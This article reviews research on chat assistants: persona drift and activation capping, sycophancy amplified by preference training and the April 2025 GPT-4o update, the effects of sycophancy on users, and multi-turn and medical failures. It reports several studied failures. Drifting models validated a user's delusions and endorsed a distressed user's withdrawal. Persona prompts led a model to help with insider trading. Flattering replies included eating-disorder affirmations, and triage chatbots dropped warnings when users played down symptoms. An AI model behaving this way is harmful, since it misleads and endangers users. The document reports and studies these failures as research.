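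To test whether the axis causes changes in behavior, the researchers pushed the models along it while they wrote. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally gave its real one. When pushed away from the Assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. In base models, pushing toward the Assistant end produced more speakers who described themselves as therapists or consultants. This supports the idea that post-training builds the Assistant out of helpful human characters that the model has already learned.

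### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues then had three other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. For each pairing of tested model and simulated user, they ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. The tested models stayed within the normal range for the Assistant in the coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. All three tested models did this with all three simulated users, none of whom was trying to break the model's safeguards.

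The researchers also sorted individual messages by whether the model stayed in character afterward. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept it in character. It drifted out of character when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed it to describe its own experience or accused it of hiding behind its training. Requests for creative writing in a particular voice had the same effect, which is less worrying because the user asked for another voice.

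The model's drift is only partly a slow slide, because its position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A change of subject can therefore bring the character back. In one test, a prompt turned Qwen into an information broker who helped with insider trading. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to the Assistant's range and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, though it had consistently complied with earlier unethical requests. Emotional conversations are probably harder to recover from, because each reply encourages the next message and neither side changes the subject.

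In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen assured the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. In another, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama and withdrew from other people. Llama endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind and did not treat the situation as an emergency. Both failures arose in conversations that a chat window invites, because people can confide in the assistant as easily as they can ask it about spreadsheets.

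It is less clear how often distance from the Assistant leads to harm. Lu and colleagues tested this by giving models a role and an unrelated question, then asking for something harmful in the next turn. Models that had moved further from the Assistant gave more harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52), and the role mattered a great deal. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Models that stayed near the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. Because this test used assigned roles, the evidence that natural drift causes harm comes mainly from a few case studies with simulated users.

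### Keeping the model in character

The researchers' remedy, activation capping, prevents the activations from moving too far from the Assistant. At selected layers of the model, the software applies this rule to every token:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length one), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis, and τ is the lowest position that capping allows. Suppose τ is 10. If the position is 12, the smaller of 12 − 10 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 7, the smaller of 7 − 10 and 0 is −3, so the rule adds three units of v and moves the position up to 10. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, which was close to the normal Assistant's average.

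The researchers tested capping on Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona willing to do harm. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a few of those scores slightly. When they replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognized the signs of serious distress.

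This is a good result for such a simple intervention, but it would not be enough alone. Without capping, the persona prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three original models, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly 26% to 35% of responses harmful. The researchers also chose the best of many settings using the same kinds of tests, which probably inflates the figure a little. The models were not frontier models, and none used the extended reasoning that is now common. In the replayed conversations, the simulated user's messages stayed the same whatever the model wrote, whereas a real person might have pushed back harder against a more cautious assistant.

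Capping also requires access to a model's internals, so for closed models only the developer can use it. A developer could start less intrusively by recording the model's position on the axis during conversations, to detect when the assistant is leaving its usual range. Lu and colleagues suggest this but did not test it on a product.

A different interface might prevent some drift. Bounded requests kept models in character, and a form or task-specific tool would accept requests of that kind. Such a tool would prevent drift by excluding the conversations that cause it, including those of people who wanted someone to talk to. Lu and colleagues varied the topic but not the interface, so their results make this plausible but don't show how well it would work.

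### One character for everyone

Having a single character helps with safety in practice because a developer has only one description to write, one character to train and one set of expectations to test. Marks and colleagues add that a human-like character should be easier to audit, because its dangerous traits would be familiar, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers can use the many examples of these traits in human writing to look for the patterns inside the model that go with them. With a dozen characters, a company would have to repeat this work for each one or leave some poorly tested.

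A single character also spreads its faults widely. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users sent just one message a week, a fault that appeared in one reply out of 100,000 would still appear 12,000 times a week. Some of this exposure comes from the shared model rather than the character, since a tax form and a tutoring app built on the same model would share many of its errors. A correction also reaches everyone, so the danger is greatest for faults that are hard to notice. Competition between companies may provide less variety than it seems to, because characters were arranged similarly in the three models Lu and colleagues studied. The models' Assistants did differ somewhat in style, as Gemma's was calm and methodical, while Llama's was warmer and more diplomatic.

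Emergent misalignment is the more serious objection, because a mistake in training the assistant to write code can affect how it answers someone asking about medicine or loneliness. Marks warned that developers may reward cheating on programming tests without noticing, so the problem could arise even if no one deliberately trains on insecure code. A company could try to contain the damage by training a separate character for code. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that context can limit how far a bad lesson spreads. But the coin-flip experiment suggests that the separation would be incomplete, since the Assistant's preferences showed up even in text attributed to the user.

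The same tendency to generalize can also help. If training the assistant to admit mistakes in code makes it more honest about medicine, the developer gets good behavior in situations the training data didn't cover. No experiment cited here compares one character with several built on the same model, so weighing the benefits against the risks is a matter of judgment. For now, one carefully specified character seems safer, mainly because developers still have trouble keeping even one stable. This makes their choice of which behavior to reward especially important, and in chat assistants much of the reward has come from people's reactions to replies.

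## How user feedback rewards agreement

Most people enjoy hearing that they are right. When developers train a chat assistant on people's reactions, it can learn to satisfy this preference along with more useful ones, such as the preference for clear and accurate answers. The result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts warrant. It can affect anything from trivia answers to marriage advice, and in the worst cases it may feed delusions or emotional dependence. It is easy to miss because the person it misleads is usually pleased with the answer.

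### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Preference training can work as a loop. A reward model learns from people's choices between replies, as with InstructGPT, or from their thumbs-up ratings, and developers adjust the assistant to score well with it. People's reactions to the adjusted assistant can then go into the next round of training.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a rater choosing reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

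P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. The same formula can be turned around to find the reward gap from the raters' choices:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose response A agrees with a user's mistaken claim, response B corrects it, and raters choose A 55% of the time. A's reward is then higher than B's by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20.

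In the next step, developers train the assistant to earn more reward, but they also penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with. The usual measure of this distance is KL divergence, which indicates how much two probability distributions differ. A number called β sets the weight of the penalty. For any β, the best possible compromise between reward and distance is:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

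If all agreeing replies earn one reward and all corrections earn another, this simplifies to:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees about 88% of the time. Training has amplified a slight preference among the raters, who favored agreement only 55% of the time. With β at 1, the model would agree 55% of the time, matching the raters' preference.

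The effect also depends on how often the model agreed with the mistake before training. With β at 0.1, a model that originally agreed 1% of the time would rise only to about 7%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general version of this result and points out that training has almost no amplifying effect when the model is already confident in the right answer whatever the user thinks. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the best-known form of preference training, and the paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.)

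The example is more complicated when replies of each kind vary in quality, as real ones do. Suppose raters choose the agreeable reply 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the mistake there is dangerous. Overall, they prefer agreement 54% of the time. But the average of the log odds is about −0.09, so gentle training would push the model slightly toward correcting users. Under stronger training, a few flattering replies with very high scores can push it back toward agreement, because the formula weights rewards exponentially.

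Shapira and colleagues checked how often publicly available reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a correct answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. The reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the output more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the rest.

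Preference training therefore discourages sycophancy on most factual prompts of this kind, although the fully trained model in their test was still more sycophantic than its predecessor. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for replies that agree with false claims. In the simple example, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the gap and leave the model agreeing as often as before. But the training software would have to recognize both the false claim and the agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the software's errors. The proposal is so far a mathematical result, and they did not train a model with it.

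### How much raters favor agreement

The 55% in the example is close to the real rate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between AI replies: Chatbot Arena; HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply; and Community Alignment, which gathers judgments from annotators in five countries. An AI grader scored how strongly each reply agreed with the user.

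Ties were the most common result. When ties were excluded, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which an assistant should do. Still, a model trained on such data might learn to agree with users whether or not they are right.

The collections differed most over claims that were wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23 percentage points. HH-RLHF's raters favored it by 3 points, and Community Alignment's slightly favored the less agreeable reply. So people do not always prefer flattery, and a company can get quite different training data depending on whom it asks and how.

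Shapira and colleagues suspect that people reward agreement most when they rate replies to their own messages, because someone who holds a misconception won't recognize that a correction is right. The Chatbot Arena result fits this explanation, but the three collections differ in too many ways to confirm it. If the explanation is right, the thumbs-up button in a chat window is an especially poor source of feedback on mistaken beliefs, because the person pressing it nearly always wrote the message.

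Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. For social harmony, the grader was to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small Llama model on the grades. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests when the instructions emphasized 20 values they had picked as likely to cause trouble, compared with 36.9% when the instructions emphasized each value's opposite. The difference is modest given that the values were chosen for this reason, but it appeared for all 20 and grew during training.

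### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained about its flattery. Some replies were dangerous. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI had also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

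Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Their hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover sycophancy, and none of the automated tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. Some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. The automated test results were good, and so were those of an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new model with those of other users. OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' concerns.

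The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem. It measured ratings, preferences between replies and how much people used the product, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well. The testers could notice the flattery partly because they were judging the replies against the Model Spec and were not asking for advice about their own lives.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when its metrics are good.

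The chat window stayed the same throughout the update, so the sudden change in behavior must have come from the model and its training. But the interface supplied some of the training signal through its rating buttons. It is unclear how much the buttons contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish separate tests of each change in the update.

### What agreement does to people

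Sycophancy is easiest to measure when it causes factual mistakes, but many people ask chat assistants about matters with no answer to look up, such as whether they treated a friend badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of question in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They collected 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

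One poster had left trash hanging on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, the top human reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their trash home. GPT-4o's reply called the poster's intention to clean up commendable and the park's failure to provide bins unfortunate.

Across 11 models, the AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that seems to be in percentage points. On ordinary advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points higher. That comparison counts only replies that explicitly took a side, which a typical model did in 885 of 3,027 replies. The models also endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions.

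On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. That alone doesn't show a bias toward the user, because the models had to choose a side, and flipping a coin would have produced about 50%. One would also need to know how often the models wrongly condemned posters whom the forum had cleared. The advice questions are better evidence because they compare the models with people who were free to approve or disapprove.

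Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts and read a single reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with GPT-4o, which had been given one of two hidden instructions. One version treated the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other treated them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint of the same title).

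People who had chatted live with the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior. The effects were larger in the two experiments where people imagined a conflict and read one reply. Their sense of being right rose by 62% and 43%, and their willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one.

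Participants nevertheless preferred the agreeable AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the experiments with imagined conflicts and live chat they trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. A company that judges its assistant by ratings and return visits would therefore conclude that the version that discourages apologies is better. This gives the company a commercial incentive to favor agreement, in addition to the effect of training on thumbs-up ratings, and the incentive would remain even if that training stopped.

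These experiments compare support with disapproval, so they don't show how either compares with a balanced reply. Cheng and colleagues had trouble creating a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as approval. They also measured intentions right after one session, among people in the United States, and did not check whether anyone later apologized. Even so, an advisor that takes only a few minutes to make people less willing to apologize could do real damage if they consult it after every argument.

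The experiments also tested two features that people often associate with chatbots. Rewriting the same advice in the voice of a close friend instead of a neutral machine did not change its effect on people's judgment of the conflict. Telling participants that a person had written the reply made them trust it more but did not change how likely they were to be swayed. The agreement itself seems to have influenced them, so a plain screen that displayed the same verdict without a friendly character might mislead people just as much.

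### Sycophancy in real conversations

Experiments with prepared questions don't show how often assistants flatter people in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. An automated grader looked for signs of sycophancy, such as caving in when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved.

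Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude sometimes agreed that the other person was at fault after hearing only the user's side. It also helped people interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest when they asked it to. Anthropic doesn't explain the high rate for spirituality. One possible reason is that both the assistant and the grader have difficulty judging what a proper correction would be when someone describes a religious experience.

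The back-and-forth of chat seems to make sycophancy worse. The sycophancy rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they did not. Part of this difference may come from the topics, because people pushed back most often in relationship conversations, where an assistant has only one side of the story. A form that gives one answer and stops would not allow this pressure, though users could still change their inputs until they got the answer they wanted.

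Another Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of its decisions. The rates also can't be compared with those of Cheng and colleagues, who used older models and a different definition. But the study shows that the average rate can be low even when rates are much higher on the questions where people most need a second opinion.

### Memory and long conversations

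Many assistants now store facts about their users and use them in new conversations. These facts can help with a recipe or a training plan, but the model can also predict from them what a user would like to hear before the user has said it.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks, for an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from those conversations, and measured how often the models failed to point out wrongdoing by the person asking.

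Short memory profiles, which summarized what a model could learn about a user, raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The full conversations had a larger effect than the profiles on Llama 4 Scout, raising its agreement by 25%. Artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the user also raised its agreement, by 15%. Neither profiles nor conversations significantly changed GPT-5.1's agreement, so memory doesn't have to make an assistant more sycophantic.

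A larger test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues helps separate the effect of knowing the user from the effect of a long conversation. They gave 14 models messages from fictional people, each written to invite agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the sender before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

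Longer conversations did not by themselves increase sycophancy. A long series of unrelated science, mathematics and coding questions lowered the rate by about 1.5 points, while a similarly long conversation containing personal details raised it by about 2. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. Developers could therefore keep personal details out of the model's input when a user asks for a factual check or a judgment of a conflict, and still use them for tasks such as suggesting dinner.

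Memory also creates a kind of sycophancy that an assistant without it cannot show in quite the same way. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant with memory will go along with a user who refers to a past exchange that is not in its records, for instance by saying that the assistant had already approved of a plan.

A budgeting tool that inserted the same profile into its prompt could have the same problem, even if the user saw only sliders and a chart. But people reveal much more about themselves in conversation than in a form, so a chat assistant usually has more material to build a profile from.

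### Taking the user's opinion out

If chat causes sycophancy by letting people state their views along with their questions, removing those views should reduce it. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, sometimes adding a right or wrong opinion. Every model did best with a right opinion, worst with a wrong one, and in between with none.

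Accuracy depended heavily on how the user worded the suggestion. When the user gave no opinion, the models answered about 57% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 28% when the user wrote "We think the answer is X", where X was wrong, and then asked what "we" think. That is an odd test, since the most literal answer to the question is X. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert had the next largest effect, cutting accuracy to about 41%. Claims about the user's own expertise or power over the model made little difference.

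Earlier work suggested that putting an opinion in the third person reduces sycophancy. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) compared prompts in which a user claims expertise and states a belief with prompts that describe an expert who holds the same belief. According to Seo and colleagues' summary, the first-person prompts produced more sycophancy. In their own test, however, an outside expert was among the most persuasive sources. The third person may therefore help only when it makes the opinion sound less authoritative.

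Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy occurs because models treat a user's opinion as one more piece of evidence and often give it too much weight. They tested recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, by repeating multiple-choice questions the models had answered correctly and adding a wrong suggestion. A wrong answer from the user misled the models more often than the same answer from an unspecified third party, but far less often than one from a textbook, an expert or a lookup tool. When the user and a seemingly reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source.

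They also tested whether the models were trying to please someone. In one condition, the prompt said that the user would see the answer and could respond. In the other, it said that only an independent grader would see it. The user's mistake had about the same influence in both. This is evidence that models don't hold back correct answers to avoid disappointing the user, at least on factual questions. Preference training could still be a cause, because it could have taught the models to give users' claims too much weight whether or not anyone is there to please.

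If this account is right, a task-specific tool would reduce factual sycophancy when its inputs left no room for the user's guess. For example, a drug-interaction checker that accepts only the names of two drugs gives the user no way to say they are fairly sure the combination is safe. Excluding guesses would also exclude some useful corrections, because users' suggestions sometimes corrected the models' mistakes. The tool would still be vulnerable to false statements in any documents it consulted.

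Personal advice is harder to protect in this way. Someone who describes an argument with their sister gives a one-sided account even if they state no opinion, and a form can't collect the sister's side from someone who doesn't know it. The factual experiments don't show whether a model would judge the argument more fairly if the user presented it as someone else's. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that factual sycophancy shares a mechanism with excessive praise or moral validation, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

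The character the assistant plays may matter more here. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) tested a model that endorsed whichever side of an issue the user took while playing a casual friend. It agreed only 5% of the time with no assigned character, and 2% when playing an expert giving an honest assessment. This is consistent with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that a friendly tone made no difference, because they changed only the style of the verdict, while here the role changed the verdict itself. Both experiments used text replies, so a company could make a similar improvement without abandoning chat.

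### How much training and small changes help

Training has already made some assistants much less sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages written to invite agreement. Before any personal information was added, the models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the low end. All 14 were answering a user's message in the ordinary way, so the chat format doesn't make a high rate inevitable. The choice of model affected the rate far more than adding personal information did.

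Anthropic reports a similar improvement in personal advice. It identified how people push back in conversations about relationships, then trained Claude on artificial conversations with the same patterns, using a copy of Claude to grade the replies against Claude's constitution. Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy in relationship guidance as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas of advice. The test was demanding because the new model had to continue real conversations in which an earlier model had already been sycophantic. However, users had chosen to share those conversations. Anthropic also changed many other things between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training.

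OpenAI's late-night edit to the system prompt suggests that smaller changes can help too. Users can also phrase questions so that they don't reveal a preferred answer. One person quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) asks about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas rather than whether they are an allergen. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it. Users who most need correction are probably also the least likely to ask for it.

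A low sycophancy score can also be misleading. In a further test by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time, but Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time. Opus 5's resistance to users' suggestions was therefore partly a general tendency to keep its own answers.

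The researchers found the same trade-off within individual models. System prompts that warned only against deferring to the user also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. In two small open models, they removed the 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that contributed most to factual sycophancy. The models kept their general abilities but became less responsive to both users' mistakes and good evidence. A developer who rewards a model only for resisting users could produce one that ignores a patient who correctly points out that it misread a dose.

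## What conversation does to users' understanding and trust

A model that accepts good corrections still depends on a user who can supply them. The user has to mention the facts that matter, and the model has to keep track of them. The user then has to find the useful part of the reply and decide how far to trust it. So a user can end up without the right answer even when the model can produce it, as happened in a large British trial of medical advice.

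### A trial with the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student who develops a terrible headache on a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chat assistant running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine.

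When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers. Many users therefore saw the right answer, usually among other suggestions, but didn't choose it. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in similar words,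 one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The trial compared chat with other ways of finding information, but a search engine differs from chat in content as well as format. No group received the same model's advice through a form or a fixed page, so we can't tell whether another interface would have helped. Participants were also acting out someone else's illness, and the models are now old. Still, the result is a strong reason not to judge a medical chatbot by its exam scores.

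### What users leave out

People often don't know which of their symptoms matter, so what they say depends on what the assistant asks. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from July 2026 in which a user told ChatGPT they were vomiting and suspected food poisoning. ChatGPT recommended fluids and bland food, listed warning signs, and only then asked four questions, including one about major medical conditions. Someone who felt too ill to read that far might never mention that they have diabetes and skipped an insulin dose, a combination that would make the vomiting a possible emergency.

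The researchers then tested three models on four invented cases that sounded harmless or vague at first. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When a system prompt instructed the models to ask about urgency first, none did this. Both conditions used chat, so the format doesn't force a model to answer too early. But the prompt didn't guarantee the right questions, since only one of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about chronic illness or medication. This was a small demonstration with scripted patients and one run per combination, and it did not include another interface.

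Users may also talk an assistant out of good advice. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users to test medical triage chatbots, which advise people on how urgently they need care. The chatbots recognized emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy and suspected meningitis in a child. When the user then played down the symptoms without adding new facts, the chatbots often withdrew their warnings and ended the conversation. A version built for Kenya initially maintained its advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios. After the developers revised it, versions based on ChatGPT and on MedGemma, an open medical model, maintained their advice in all 9. Satisfaction ratings would probably not have revealed the problem, since a worried person may be grateful to hear that nothing is wrong.

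Family and friends can have the same influence. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which advice on borderline cases changed much more often when family or friends minimized the symptoms, and most of the changes were toward less urgent care. Neither study compared chat with another format. Users could also give falsely reassuring answers to a questionnaire, but it would be easier to design a questionnaire that lowers the risk estimate only when a user reports a new medical fact.

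Even so, follow-up questions are one of the best reasons to use conversation. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant developed at Google that asks for missing details. In an early study, 8 of 10 people preferred a version that asked questions for four turns before it answered. In the next study, the assistant placed its questions in or after long answers, and only 1 of 10 people answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical.

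The researchers responded by putting the assistant's questions in the main column and the best answer so far in a second column. In a randomized study, 130 people tried both this assistant and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose first replies contained no questions about 90% of the time, on their own health questions. They found the question-asking assistant more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. The layout and the model's behavior changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. It measured satisfaction, not whether anyone made a better medical decision.

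In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026), a chatbot called AMIE interviewed real patients before their urgent-care appointments and suggested possible diagnoses for them to discuss with a clinician. The suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the supervisors watching the conversations never had to stop one. Every patient used the chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether a written questionnaire would have worked as well. The patients also saw a clinician who could catch the chatbot's mistakes, which someone using a chatbot alone at home doesn't have.

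Many people use chatbots without that check. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 survey by KFF, a health policy organization, in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Chat is valuable here because someone can write "my leg is sore" without knowing the word "thrombosis". An expert database may require the correct term, and its greater accuracy doesn't help people who can't use it. But those people may also know too little to notice when a chatbot fails to ask a relevant question.

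### How models lose track over several turns

Even when a user eventually provides every relevant fact, the order and timing can still matter. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) showed this by giving models the same tasks in one message or spread over several. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In the conversational version, the user first asks how long Jay will need, then reveals the numbers one at a time. If the melting comes up last, a model may already have answered "three hours" and may then have trouble abandoning that answer.

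The researchers tested 15 models on programming, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, descriptions of data, and summaries. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, spreading the information over several turns reduced performance by an average of 39%. When they listed the same fragments in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording the information as fragments explains little of the loss.

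They also ran each task ten times to separate two kinds of failure:

aptitude = 90th-percentile score

unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

A model that scores 90 in a good run and 40 in a bad one has an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 50. Conversation reduced aptitude by 16% but more than doubled unreliability. The models could often still solve the problem, but their success depended much more on chance. Two turns were enough to cause the effect. The researchers attribute it partly to models guessing at missing details, offering complete answers too soon and then relying on those answers.

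This is one of the cleanest comparisons of formats available, since the models and tasks stayed the same and only the delivery changed. However, another AI model played the user, and the conversations were artificial because information was strictly given out a little at a time. A person might notice a wrong answer and start again, or might change their mind and make matters worse.

Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average accuracy loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming tasks.

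Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested harder conversations, in which simulated users revealed details gradually, corrected earlier ones and switched from one task to a related one. After six such changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 99% to 80.5%, and all nine models tested lost between 16 and 22 points. Results on real programming problems varied much more. GPT-5.5 fell only from 86% to 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 86% to 84%, but GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. Several models, including GPT-5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn. DeepSeek V3.2 lost nothing, but the researchers had doubled its limit, so the programming scores partly reflect how the test was set up.

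Chat assistants can give worse answers when a user reveals a question piece by piece, even if they can look things up. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, most of them connected to a document search. When the user revealed a question this way, answer quality fell by an average of 11.7%, even though the search used everything the user had said so far. For several search methods, most of the drop came from the conversational wording, which made the search return worse documents. Gemma 4 31B's answers got almost no worse on average, so the drop isn't inevitable.

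*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) found that GPT-5's average score on real patients' questions fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the follow-up. This is weaker evidence about the format, because the follow-ups were different questions and may have been harder.

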